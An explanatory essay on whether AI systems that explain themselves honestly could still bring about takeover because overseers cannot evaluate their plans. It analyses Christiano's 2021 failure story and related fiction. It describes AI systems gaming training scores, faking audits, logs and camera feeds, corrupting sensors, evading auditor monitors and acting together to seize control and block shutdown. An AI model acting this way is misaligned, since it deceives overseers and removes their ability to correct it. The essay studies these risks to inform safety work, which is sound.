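# Honest but incomprehensible AI explanations as a route to AI takeover

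## What does it mean for an AI's explanation to be honest but not understood?

An AI takeover is a lasting shift of the power to decide what happens from people to AI systems, whether by force or gradually. In many accounts of how this could happen, a system deceives its supervisors about its aims until they can no longer stop it. In a smaller number, the systems explain their plans and designs truthfully, but people cannot judge the explanations and over time come to approve whatever the systems propose. These accounts matter in practice because much safety research aims to make AI systems honest. If people can lose control even when AI systems tell them only the truth, honesty protects them less than one might hope.

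### Honest, truthful and misleading

A system is honest if it asserts only what it believes and does not try to create false beliefs. Here, a system "believes" something if it represents it internally as true. Truthfulness depends instead on whether the statements are true, so an honest system with a mistaken picture of the world will assert falsehoods. *Truthful AI* (2021), a study of how to develop and govern AI that does not lie, defines honesty, lies and standards of truthfulness separately. It also proposes ways to judge whether a statement is a "negligent falsehood", roughly a false statement that the system should have been able to avoid. All of these are standards for what a system asserts. They do not cover what the listener ends up knowing, which can go wrong in four ways.

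An explanation can be honest and still not be understood. Suppose a haematologist spends twenty minutes telling a patient exactly how a blood-thinning drug acts, including every risk and interaction. Her account is accurate and complete, but the patient nods, follows almost none of it, and signs the consent form. This is different from a lie, a misleading truth or an omission. A car dealer lies if he tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident when he straightened its bodywork last week. A teenager misleads with the truth if his father asks whether he smoked at a party and he replies that his friends smoked all evening and the smell gets into everything, which leads his father to the false conclusion he intended. A letting agent omits something if they show a flat on a Sunday afternoon and don't mention the nightclub below, which opens on Fridays.

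The dealer and the teenager are both dishonest, since each tries to plant a false belief. The agent's case depends on why she kept quiet. She was dishonest too if she hoped the tenant would assume the nights were quiet, but honest and unhelpful if she never thought of the club. The haematologist is honest on any reading. Her patient may still go home with a false belief, for instance that the drug is harmless, and in that sense her explanation was misleading, although she said nothing false and didn't mean to deceive. An explanation can therefore be honest, complete and misleading. There is a separate literature on omissions, including a story about a fusion generator whose design also makes a bomb easy to build. The patient's case is harder because saying more, the obvious remedy for an omission, may leave him worse off.

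### Opacity and legibility

Philosophers of science have faced a problem like the patient's with computer simulations, which involve more steps than any scientist can inspect. In 2009 Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on knowledge of its results. By this definition, the drug's action is opaque to the patient but clear to the haematologist, and it might become clear to the patient after a few years of study. Humphreys used a stricter term, *essential opacity*, for a process that a person could never fully know because of the kind of mind they have.

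Two later accounts of opacity bear more directly on oversight. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, emphasizes time. He calls a process opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from a known input to a known desirable output soon enough to be of use. For Beisbart, a philosopher at Bern, a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. Including "understand" matters for honest AI. Such a system could provide a complete list of steps, and a diligent reader could come to know every one, which would remove the opacity on a narrow reading of Humphreys. On Beisbart's account much of it could remain, because the reader might still not see why the steps produce the outcome.

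Regulators and engineers call the opposite quality legibility. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a companion report on AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. The report lists legibility ninth among its ten principles and defines it as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making, including its planning logic, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, in terms accessible to deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders. It distinguishes this from auditability, which requires only that someone can reconstruct what the agent did. Because a full and accurate log makes an agent auditable without making it legible, the report asks developers to build interfaces that make plans comprehensible instead of listing actions in opaque logs.

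The principle assumes that an agent's plans can always be explained in accessible terms. That is surely true for an agent that books travel, but there are three reasons to doubt it for plans at or beyond the limit of human expertise.

### Three sources of incomprehension

**Volume.** Suppose a system proposes to rebuild a country's power grid through 10,000 linked changes and truthfully describes each in a sentence or two. At a minute per change, one person could read the list in about four working weeks. But changes that are harmless alone may do damage together, and 10,000 changes form 49,995,000 pairs. One person checking a pair a minute without a break would need about 95 years. A thousand reviewers working ordinary hours could finish the pairs in about five months, but they would need almost 1,400 years to check the nearly 167 billion combinations of three. This is opacity in Schliesser's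 sense, since every step is open to inspection but the decision is due before anyone can inspect them all.

The arithmetic makes a well-designed plan look worse than it is. Most pairs of changes in a power grid cannot affect each other, and engineers keep parts separate so that nobody has to examine every combination. But somebody must still establish that the parts are separate. If the overseers (the people or bodies who must approve, reject or correct what the system proposes) cannot check this, they again have to take the system's word for it.

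Readers can fail to understand even a short explanation if they lack a concept it depends on. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines people of the eleventh century who want to cool a house. A plan to run cold river water over surfaces indoors would make sense to them. If they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would not recognise it as a good solution, because they would not know the facts needed to see why it works. He calls a system strongly uncontainable when it can win by means that people did not imagine, could not invent and would not understand from a glimpse in advance. *AGI Ruin*, his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), last updated in 2025, sets the example in the thirteenth century and adds that people see the design correctly and still cannot tell from it why the air comes out cold.

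To extend the example, suppose a skilled smith is given every part and a faultless set of instructions. He might follow each step, assemble the machine, connect the power source that came with it, and be astonished by the cold air. He would have understood every instruction without knowing that a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates at low pressure and releases heat when it condenses at high pressure.

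He could learn that, however. Nobody explains the machine in Yudkowsky's example, whereas an honest and helpful system would try. The example therefore shows that people can fail to understand a true design, but not that they would fail to understand a true explanation. For that, the missing concepts would have to be too many to teach in the time available, or impossible for humans to learn, which is Humphreys's essential opacity. Yudkowsky does hold something like this stronger view. In MIRI's essay he writes that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He adds that nobody knows what GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, is thinking, and that in his view whatever goes on inside it is very likely alien. He offers this as a conjecture, and since such models learn largely from human writing, there is some reason to expect more overlap with human concepts than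 he allows.

How well people can follow an AI depends at least as much on the domain as on the AI itself. Yudkowsky points out that a program less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it searches options that people handle badly. But even a perfect player of noughts and crosses is easy to understand for someone who knows the basic strategy, as long as the player acts only within the game.

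**Consequences that nobody foresees.** Someone may understand a plan completely and still not know everything it will do. The engineers who adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 knew how their machines worked, and they truthfully described the gases as non-flammable and low in toxicity. Chemists did not recognise the threat to the ozone layer until the 1970s, so no explanation given in 1930 could have included it.

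In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky makes this a general claim about powerful AI. Because a system's outputs pass through a large and partly unknown world before they have their effects, he concludes that people cannot inspect an output and determine whether its consequences will be good. He adds that an AI whose actions people could fully understand in advance, including their effects, would be much weaker than humans in the domain where it acts. His argument does not rely on deception, which he raises as a separate problem. But people cannot foresee "all the effects" of human plans either. Overseers of a power grid only need to know whether a plan will cause a few particular disasters, and above all whether they will still be able to change course. Yudkowsky's argument does not show that nobody could find that out.

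### Understanding, evaluating and verifying

That reply depends on distinguishing three activities. Understanding an explanation means grasping what it states and why each step leads to the next. Evaluating a plan means judging from one's own understanding whether it is good, which also takes some ability to foresee its effects and a view of which effects are worth having. Verifying a claim means establishing by a reliable check that it is true, which people can do without knowing why it is true. For example, anyone who can multiply can verify that 8,051 is 83 × 97 without knowing how somebody found the factors.

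The eleventh-century household could verify that the air conditioner cools by switching it on and holding a hand in front of it, but they would not have evaluated the machine, because they still would not know whether the gas in the pipes is poisonous. Yudkowsky's condition that nobody runs the machine is artificial for a household appliance, since the family can try it for an afternoon and throw it out. The condition matters for a plan that might take away people's power to reverse it, because a full-scale trial could itself be the event they wanted to avoid.

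If overseers can't evaluate a proposal or verify the important claims about it, they can either reject it or defer, which means accepting it because of who or what made it.

### The argument

The case that honesty is not enough then runs as follows.

1. The system is honest.
2. Some of its plans exceed what its overseers can evaluate.
3. The overseers approve such plans anyway.
4. Some of the plans they approve remove their control.

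If all four hold, people can lose control to a system that never deceived them.

The opening premise is an assumption, made to see what would follow from it. Current systems do not clearly satisfy it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's companion report cites research by the AI company Anthropic which suggests that the reasoning a model writes out is not always faithful to the reasoning that produced its answer. Whether training can make a system honest about matters its trainers cannot check is a separate question. The same report has some evidence for premise 3 from current products. Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, both identify "approval fatigue" as a weakness of agents that ask permission for each action. Users get used to the prompts and start to approve without scrutiny. This makes the premise plausible but does not settle it, because a ministry approving a new power grid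 has much more at stake than people using an office assistant, and might therefore be more careful.

Premise 2 is only about whether overseers can evaluate a plan. Overseers who cannot might still be able to verify the single claim that the plan leaves them able to stop the system and undo its work. The argument succeeds only if they cannot verify this claim, or if they can but do not.

It also needs a reason why an honest system would propose plans that remove people's control. One possible reason is misaligned aims, meaning aims that differ from what the system's developers or users want. Honesty constrains only what a system asserts, so a misaligned system could propose a plan that serves its own ends, describe it accurately, and win approval from people who cannot foresee its consequences. The companion report states that its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning,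 but not agents that pursue misaligned goals while functioning exactly as engineered.

The other possibility is that the system sincerely but wrongly believes the plan is safe. The two cases call for different remedies. A misaligned system that knows its plan will end human control represents that fact internally, and if the system is honest, a well-chosen question might reveal it. A mistaken system does not know that its plan will have this effect, so it would give the same reassuring answer however carefully its overseers asked. Errors are less likely than misaligned aims to push successive plans in the same direction. People can usually repair the damage from an isolated error, but they cannot count on doing so if the error removes their power to make repairs.

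## How do people lose control in Christiano's 2021 story?

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a short, informal piece of fiction by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. In it, people hand the economy, and then their own defence, to AI systems whose work they can no longer evaluate. "Outer" in the title means roughly that the systems pursue what their training rewarded, but the training rewarded the wrong thing. The story shows clearly how overseers could lose the ability to judge plans and approve them anyway. It fits less well with this report's premise that the systems are honest.

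### A boom that people can still follow

At the start, AI systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. They design robots and help write the code that brings AI into more industries. AI systems in finance choose investments using complicated forecasts and audits from other AI systems. Nobody knows whether this is a bubble, but investors can see huge solar farms going up and are afraid of missing out. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and the US Department of Defense uses it to help decide which to buy. US policy puts speed first because a country that falls even a few years behind China might no longer matter.

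Christiano writes that up to this point, everything "kind of makes sense to humans". An engineer can look at a proposed factory and tell whether the design is good, so developers can train an AI design system on engineers' opinions of its proposals.

Then engineers no longer know exactly what the robots in a plant are doing or why, so they cannot judge how a design trades quality against robustness and cost. The case for an investment comes to depend on claims about the whole economy over the next six months, and investors cannot assess even the claims they recognise, such as a forecast of the electricity price. Nobody can work out how a war would go if each side were shooting down billions of drones and disrupting the other's communications. This can happen even if the systems hide nothing, because there is too much to follow and most of it is unfamiliar.

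### Judging by results

People respond by judging systems by their results. They approve a system because its measured outcomes look good, without following how it gets them. In the story, Amazon pays its shareholders, American cities survive elaborate war games, customers like the products, and the numbers in people's accounts go up.

Most people already treat their bank or power company this way, and it isn't foolish. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano says he wouldn't know what was going on in an Amazon warehouse if someone showed him one. He doesn't think it inherently bad if only AI systems understand some things. But somebody at Amazon understands the warehouse today, while in the story eventually no human understands what is going on. One reader thought the story would read much the same with "complex financial product" in place of "AI".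 He was thinking of the years before the 2007–08 financial crisis, when even specialists admitted they didn't fully understand what they were selling, and carried on because it made so much money.

Judging by results also changes how developers train AI systems. In training, they score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If they understand the work, they can score a proposal before anyone acts on it, for example by marking down a factory design with no fire exits. If they don't, they have to build the factory and score the measured results. Christiano argues in the talk that the less people understand a domain, the more they will train AI on outcomes, much as someone selecting an organism looks at how well it does and not at how it makes decisions. He makes the same point in a later interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*,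 where he says that all people can still do is ask for something that works well.

Such training rewards whatever makes the measurements look good, which is usually good work but can also be tampering with the measurements. People's failure to understand the systems therefore creates an incentive for the systems to become dishonest.

### Early frauds and their repair

In the story, some systems soon cheat. An investor's AI adviser puts his money into a Ponzi scheme, and he finds out when he tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent quarterly report even though there is no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as corrupted communications from it make everything look fine.

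People discover these frauds and fix them without much difficulty. Developers penalise a system heavily if a fraud comes to light, even months later. They score a factory on the corrected audit instead of the original, and they use satellites to check reports from the city. The systems learn to treat an early figure only as evidence about the real goal, which includes having nothing look suspicious the next year. People also audit the auditors. Cameras in an auditor's office would record a threat, and if someone tampered with the link to one camera, a hundred others would record the tampering.

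Unfortunately a penalty can teach either of two lessons. A system may learn not to commit fraud, or it may learn not to commit fraud that people will discover. In his 2023 talk Christiano calls this a "fork in the road" and says that it is unclear which way training would go. He lists the possible tricks in order of ambition:

- flattering or deceiving the person who gives the score
- writing code that defeats the simple tests used to check it
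- creating false logs to hide errors
- replacing the software on a server, so that anyone who investigates remotely sees nothing wrong
- taking power from people altogether, so that nobody can go back and lower the score.

Everything on this list except the last item would be a mistake for a system that pursues high scores and expects people to check more carefully after each incident. It would give up small frauds, just as a reformed system would. Several years without a scandal would therefore be weak evidence of which lesson people's systems had learned.

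### Rules that people know only to work

Meanwhile the automated economy becomes stranger. Factories mostly make parts for other factories. Academics stop contributing to engineering and instead study the machines that AI has designed. Chief executives still decide what to delegate, but they need talking points from AI assistants to sound as if they understand their companies. The commanders of the automated army do not understand it either.

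Drones become a public danger, and nobody can easily trace an attack to a person or company. A city without good automated defences would be open to drones that steal, kidnap and extort. Governments solve the problem with regulations that make attacks traceable, and states sign treaties against the worst offences. People do not understand how any of this works. They know there are many more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping, that someone has to pay when a drone does damage, and that no one is dying. They can tell whether a proposed rule would make the country less competitive, and they strongly prefer rules that would not.

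In the previous section's terms, people have verified a claim without evaluating the plan behind it. The check is reasonable, because at this stage it would be hard to conceal a wave of kidnappings. But it covers only what the rules have done so far. A network that can trace every drone in a city might also be able to find anyone who tries to switch it off, and people can't tell from a low crime rate whether it could.

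### Tutors and watchdogs

People in the story are better educated than ever, and they have extremely capable AI tutors to explain what is happening in the world. Nothing Christiano writes suggests that the tutors lie. They fail because the automated world changes faster than people can learn about it. Suppose an engineer needs two years with a tutor to learn how a factory works, and AI systems redesign the factory every six months. By the time she finishes, her earliest lessons are four designs out of date, although every lesson was true when she heard it.

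Other AI systems act as watchdogs. For a time they can explain why some development is likely to cause trouble later, and people act on their warnings. Eventually people can't tell real warnings from bogus ones. A watchdog trained to look for frightening possibilities can always find one, so people grow numb to the warnings. When somebody investigates, some AI auditors report no problem. Others, which developers have trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but say they can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. The investigators can visit a factory and take it apart, but they find only a huge number of robots and components they can't make sense of.

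An example shows why such warnings are useless. Suppose that 100 of a country's 100,000 factories are dangerous. A fairly good auditor might raise the alarm at 90 of the dangerous factories and, by mistake, at 999 (1 per cent) of the safe ones. About one alarm in twelve would then be genuine, and inspectors could usefully follow them up. If the auditor instead raised the alarm at every factory, or reported that every factory was safe, the chance that any given factory was dangerous would still be one in a thousand, as it was before the audit.

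People would normally judge which auditors to believe by their track records, but that requires known failures to compare with the auditors' warnings. By this stage, the penalties have trained away the failures that people can see. People could still plant a fault in a factory and see which auditors notice it. That would be a sensible test, but only for faults that somebody had thought of.

In the comments under the story, Christiano counts the sceptical auditors among the misaligned systems and rejects the reading that they are honest experts whom nobody can understand. His reason is that they frighten or comfort people according to what people asked for, and none of them honestly explains what is going on. If one of them warns of a real danger, it may well be right by accident. But if an honest auditor knew of the danger and could not demonstrate it, its report would look exactly like the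 others, and people would have no reason to single it out. This part of the story best supports the view that honesty is not enough.

The argument works only if the danger is impossible to demonstrate. One reader asked why no AI inspector would expose the plan to seize the cameras, when people would reward it for doing so. Christiano replied that the plan would have to be one that does not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or interactions between computer systems that people cannot work out and that are impractical to simulate. If people could follow the demonstrations, he wrote, they would train some systems to explain the risks. He acknowledged that this is one of the main ways the story is more pessimistic than his own expectations.

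### Why nobody stops the machines

The disaster takes years to arrive, and for much of the story people could still prevent it. They understand enough to scrap the new factories, or to leave them idle while experts find out what they do. Many are frightened, and Christiano compares them to passengers on a train that is already moving too fast to jump off and is still accelerating.

People carry on mainly because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. Its AI systems can show it good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China did not, so accurate information that people fully understand helps keep them from stopping. Life is also pleasant, with beautiful new homes and excellent products, and it is hard to say what the harm is as long as things seem to be on track.

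When Patel asked how much his scenarios depend on such races, Christiano answered that AI systems would eventually be able to prevent people from turning them off, but that competition would probably make turning them off too damaging long before then. For example, a country whose robot army is fighting off an invasion cannot switch off the robots just because something odd has happened. He thinks competition also explains why people would deploy systems they don't understand, since each developer can point to others who might be more reckless.

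In an interview with Filan (2021), recorded some months after the story appeared, Christiano added that people might have nothing else as efficient to delegate to. They might also be unsure whether things were going badly until the AI systems had taken over the means people would use to replace them. He expected people not to resist very hard and the world to "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to someone who is rich on paper but whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything, and who can never find out whom to hold responsible.

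If the race is what prevents people from stopping, an agreement between the competitors could let them stop together. A reader suggested that AI negotiators might broker one, and Christiano replied that this was not infeasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. In a more recent interview, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, discusses how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. Neither government would need to understand the AI systems to make such an agreement, but each would need to check that the other had stopped. In the story they would have to sign early, because later the instruments for checking are made by AI.

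### Why better sensors do not help

Since people neither understand the machines nor stop them, the outcome depends on the measurements used in training. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares these measurements, which include camera feeds, human ratings and economic statistics, to a window through which a system sees the world. As long as the window is wide, the easiest way to make the view look good is to make the world good. Asking the AI systems to keep widening the window would therefore seem natural.

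Christiano objects that any system designing a new sensor has to optimise something people can already measure. Suppose developers train an AI to design better security cameras, and score each design by how well its reports agree with later audits. A camera may lose marks for revealing something the audits miss, but it won't lose any for a flaw that the audits also miss. The AI will become very good at designing cameras that match the existing instruments, but it won't be rewarded for extending what people can detect.

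According to Christiano, sensors really improve only when people anticipate a new kind of trouble or recognise a good idea for detecting it. In the hidden-fault test above, for example, somebody who has thought of a way to fool the cameras can try it and see whether it works. People have always been slow at this, and by the end of the story they are hopelessly slow compared with the machines. To find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons, they have to ask another AI system, which developers have also trained to make sure that nobody ever reports trouble.

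People finally lose control when the systems for detecting problems fail and no report shows the failure. AI systems insert vulnerabilities into sensors, disrupt communications, and destroy other sensors too fast for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Experts are not especially surprised, because there was no single event they could have prevented had they known about it.

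### Does nobody lie?

The story is sometimes useful as an example of people losing control because they don't understand what is happening, but the systems in it are not honest. Actions can deceive as well as statements. Someone who feeds a false picture to a security guard's screen deceives the guard without speaking to him, and the machines that corrupt the cameras deceive people in the same way. By the very end, perhaps, there is hardly anyone left to deceive, and the machines fill the data centres with good news for the sake of the score. Until then, however, they need people to believe the reports.

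The machines also deceive people before the takeover. In the comments, Christiano gives the example of a machine organising a Ponzi scheme, which arranges a financial statement so that an auditor will look elsewhere. The machine chooses this action because it deceives, and can predict that its user would object. Christiano also says that the machines that build and defend the sensor networks deliberately insert the weaknesses that attackers later use.

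One reader asked whether the individual machines were misaligned or only the system as a whole. Christiano answered that every machine is misaligned, because each searches for plans whose outcomes people will judge good in hindsight. Usually the best way to earn that judgement is to do what people want, but in the last stage it is to control what people see, and the machines get the judgement they were aiming for. Christiano explicitly rejects the reading that the machines mean well and are frustrated by the way they interact.

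He also says that aligned systems would have explained the risks to people as well as they could, including how the sensors might be corrupted and which policies would prevent it. An honest but misaligned system might not have volunteered so much, but it could not have faked the camera feeds, so people would have had a chance to see that something was wrong.

People's failure to understand their machines therefore matters in the story mainly because it leads to deceit. People train the machines on results, which rewards tampering, and they can't notice the tampering or believe an accurate warning about it. If the machines were all honest, the failure of the tutors and the warnings would be the only problem left.

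### How likely Christiano thought it was

In Christiano's story, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes and did not present it as a forecast. Multiplying the percentiles would not give the story's probability, because they only describe how far the story is from his central guess and because the axes are related (harder alignment makes a worse outcome more likely).

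Christiano guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years to get from a world that is "kind of weird" to one changing beyond recognition. The story is set near the 3-year end, which felt a bit fast to him. He would find the story significantly less frightening if the transition were much slower, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

The most important omission is alignment research done with the help of AI. Christiano expected a huge amount of it but left it out of the story because he saw a reasonable chance that alignment isn't very tractable. When a reader asked why researchers in the story don't have AI advisers criticise one another's proposals, he replied that developers had probably trained the story's systems with methods of that kind, or better ones. His reply stipulates that these methods fail, without giving a reason to expect them to. In the same discussion,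 he thought it more likely that AI systems would have enough time to solve alignment, or help people in some other way, before events became incomprehensible.

He also doubted that society would be so competent and united. He thought a likely alternative was that AI systems would commit fraud everywhere much earlier and the mechanisms for correcting them would collapse. People would then at least know they were in trouble. He thought one of the least realistic parts of the story was that every system keeps pursuing what its training rewarded. Systems might instead acquire some unrelated goal and behave well in training only so that they could gain power later. Such systems would probably turn on people sooner.

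In his 2023 talk he made a similar case with more confidence, describing takeover by widely deployed AI systems as the most likely route to catastrophe. He thought the failures he described were fairly plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent, but not very likely. He also addressed why so many separate systems would fail together, which the story leaves unclear. In the comments he had said that the machines are not all on the same side and compete constantly, like the marketing departments of rival burger chains. In the talk he compared them to potential members of a coup. While people are in control, a system that misbehaves gains nothing, because other systems will oppose it or report it. Once enough of them could succeed together, each has a reason to join if it expects the others to, and a war or some other shock might be enough to make them act.

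For this reason he told Patel that the failure itself might well be abrupt, even after years of people gradually losing control of events. Things would then start to happen that anyone could recognise as bad, and people would either use that evidence to correct the systems or find that they no longer could.

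## Which other stories of lost control work without a lie?

The machines in Christiano's 2021 story deceive people well before the end, so the story can't show that people could lose control to honest systems. Several other stories come closer, and three of them are fiction. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is about machines that run the world economy. Ted Chiang (2000) wrote a one-page piece for *Nature*, which he later renamed "The Evolution of Human Science", about scientists who can only interpret research they cannot do. "The Whispering Earring", about an earring that gives excellent advice, first appeared in a blog post by Scott Alexander (2012), *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*.

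AI researchers wrote the others. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world that humans gradually lose control of. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes automated companies that trade with one another until nobody can stop them. In the fusion generator story, a user gets a working design and never asks whether it would also help someone build a bomb. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast with two endings, is a useful contrast because its AI systems lie.

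| Story | Does a system state anything false? | Does it withhold anything? | Do people get an explanation? | Why do they go along? | What does the system aim at? | Where do people lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Whispering Earring" (Alexander) | No | The reason for its first warning | No | The advice always works | Better choices for the wearer | Gradually, as obeying becomes a reflex |
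| "The Evitable Conflict" (Asimov) | Arguably, to people it expects to disobey | The cause of small economic faults | No | The economy runs well | Humanity's good, as the Machines judge it | Before the story opens |
| "The Evolution of Human Science" (Chiang) | Apparently not | Not deliberately | Yes, in cryptic translation | Nobody asks for their approval | Research, by altered humans | They lose science, not clearly power |
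| Production web (Critch) | It doesn't need to | Not deliberately | Very little | Goods are cheap and rivals are fast | Production | When they depend on companies they can't shut down |
| Fusion generator | No | A danger nobody asks about | Yes, a usable design | The design works | Answering the request | When the design spreads among people |
| *What failure looks like*, first part (Christiano) | Yes | Yes | Yes, convincing but slanted | Measured results look good | Goals that are easy to measure | At no definite point |
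| Christiano's 2021 story | Yes | Yes | Yes, from tutors who can't keep up | Results look good, and stopping means losing a race | High scores in training | When machines seize the sensors |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Yes | Yes | Yes, some confusing on purpose | A good record, and fear of China | Its own growth and safety | Around the end of 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The Chinese system does; the American one is honest with its overseers | Some things, from the public | Yes, but staff can't keep up | Tests look good, and fear of China | In America, what its developers specified | In China; a small group keeps control in America |

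### Good advice without reasons

The earring's advice is always right. Each suggestion is better than anything the wearer would have thought of herself, though following it won't necessarily make her a king. The first suggestion is that she would be better off without the earring. If she ignores this advice, the earring never repeats it.

At first the earring advises its wearer only on major decisions. Later it tells her when to sleep and what to eat for breakfast. Finally it switches to a language of hisses and clicks that stand for movements of single muscles, and she learns to obey them without thinking. Wearers end up rich and much loved, and there is no record of anyone regretting the advice. But the priests who prepare the dead for burial find that the wearers' neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, has wasted away, while the parts that handle reflexes have grown.

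The wearer hears nothing false, and the first thing she hears is the most important, but she isn't told why. She could easily have understood that keeping the earring on would eventually stop her from making her own decisions, so the problem is not that the explanation was too difficult for her. Her mistake is to judge the earring by its results. On any given day its suggestion is better than her own plan, but this comparison leaves out what years of obedience will do to her ability to plan. The wearers' lack of regret is weak evidence in the earring's favour, because they have lost the kind of reflection that regret requires.

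People disagree about whether the story describes a harm. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* disputes the common reading that the story warns against handing one's agency to something that only seems benevolent. The earring first tells its wearers to take it off, which it probably wouldn't do if it wanted to capture them. But the wearer still permanently loses the power to decide, whatever the earring intends.

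A visitor called Kadmi Rachumion shows how someone could have stopped this. He checks the records, confirms that the first suggestion is always the same, and gets the priests to admit what they saw in the bodies. Then he puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and advises the city to lock it away. Much of his evidence comes from people who looked at more than the wearers' success.

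The people in Asimov's story also accept instructions without reasons. His Machines are supercomputers that manage the economy in 2052. According to Deseret News (2026), people trust them because they have ended shortages, famine and unemployment, and because the Three Laws of Robotics are supposed to ensure that they look after people. Nobody could check their designs in detail, because engineers had used one artificial brain to design a better one and reached the Machines after ten such steps.

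Then small faults appear. A canal is behind schedule and a steel company has produced too much. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks about the faults, and the Machines reply that the matter admits of no explanation. Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, points out that this doesn't deny that an explanation exists. She believes the Machines are causing the faults themselves to move their human opponents out of influential jobs, and are keeping quiet because the truth would hurt people. Byerley understands her theory immediately. If she is right, the Machines are choosing to withhold an explanation that people could understand.

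Calvin also thinks that the Machines allow for disobedience. Suppose the best output for a factory is 100 tons and its manager always cuts his targets by 10 per cent. A Machine could tell him to make 111 tons, and the factory would produce almost exactly 100. If that is an order, it is neither true nor false. But if he had asked how much the factory ought to produce, 111 tons would be a false answer by the Machine's own calculation.

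But by then the Machines are already in charge. According to Asimov Reviews, a site about his fiction, people had handed over the economy long before because it was so difficult to manage. Nobody had to trick them into it. When Byerley complains that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one, since it was always subject to economic and social forces it didn't understand. Her reply is only partly convincing, because a government that misunderstands its economy can still change course when a policy fails, while Byerley can't even find out whether anything has failed.

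### Explanations that people cannot use

Chiang's story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Ordinary scientists have been surpassed by "metahumans", people whose parents had them genetically modified before birth. Metahumans share findings through digital neural transfer, a direct link that works only with brains like theirs. Everyone else gets translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant humans. This is close to Humphreys's essential opacity, because an adult could not acquire the right kind of brain through study.

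Human scientists have become interpreters. Some decipher the translations, others take apart devices built on metahuman science, and a few study metahuman laboratories from a distance. Experiments recently confirmed one scholar's reading of publications on the genetics of tissue compatibility. This shows that people can sometimes verify what they worked out from a text they only half understood, but the publications were ten years old, which would be much too late for anyone deciding whether to allow the research. The scientists who watch a huge particle collider under the Gobi Desert use a portable detector that metahumans invented, and they don't know how it works.

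None of this involves a lie, and the metahumans don't seem to hide anything on purpose. They stopped using a medium that others can follow. But they aren't machines, and they never ask ordinary people to approve a plan. The editor insists that humans are in no danger of extinction and live in an economy of abundance. As the editor of a journal for human scientists, he or she has an obvious reason to sound cheerful, but nothing in the story contradicts these claims. Chiang therefore shows that people could fall permanently behind an honest research community, but not that they would lose power over their own lives.

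### Companies that drift away from people

In Critch's story, people lose power as companies automate. Companies adopt software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers soon let it manage their staff directly. Automated companies negotiate faster than others, so they increasingly trade with each other. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can mine, build and manufacture almost anything without outside help. The companies replace their human workers, who get generous retirement packages, and sell excellent goods very cheaply.

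Regulators can't work out how the companies produce so much. The companies have given up ordinary money because banks are too slow for them, and a human auditor can learn very little from their records. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Courts see no harm to consumers, because prices are low. Eventually everyone realises that the companies aren't pursuing human welfare, but by then people depend on them for basic needs and the factories are too well defended to close. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, until nobody can survive.

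Nobody has to say anything false for this to happen. Critch argues that the danger comes from a process, here competition to produce, that would continue whichever companies took part. One objection is that a company whose AI really served its shareholders could be just as automated and quick to trade, and it is hard to see when it would spend its resources on killing those shareholders. Critch could answer that such a company would fall behind less scrupulous rivals whenever it held back. That may be true, but then the outcome depends on the rivals having bad aims, or on people choosing growth even after a warning. It also depends on the warning coming late, because if honest systems predicted the water shortage and told people about it twenty years in advance, governments would have a chance to act together.

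The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a similar drift, but it involves a lot of deception. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A system can learn by trial and error how to make Bob vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should, because no quick measurement would show whether it had helped. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so society gets better and better at the measurable goals. Christiano expects companies to profit by manipulating customers, and law enforcement to create a false sense of security by hiding its failures. He also expects investors who try to do some good with their money to be surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact.

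All of these require false beliefs. If an investor paid for a hospital that nobody built, an honest adviser would have to tell him so when he asked about it. The essay says that human reasoning loses to "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception", and that there may never be a definite moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

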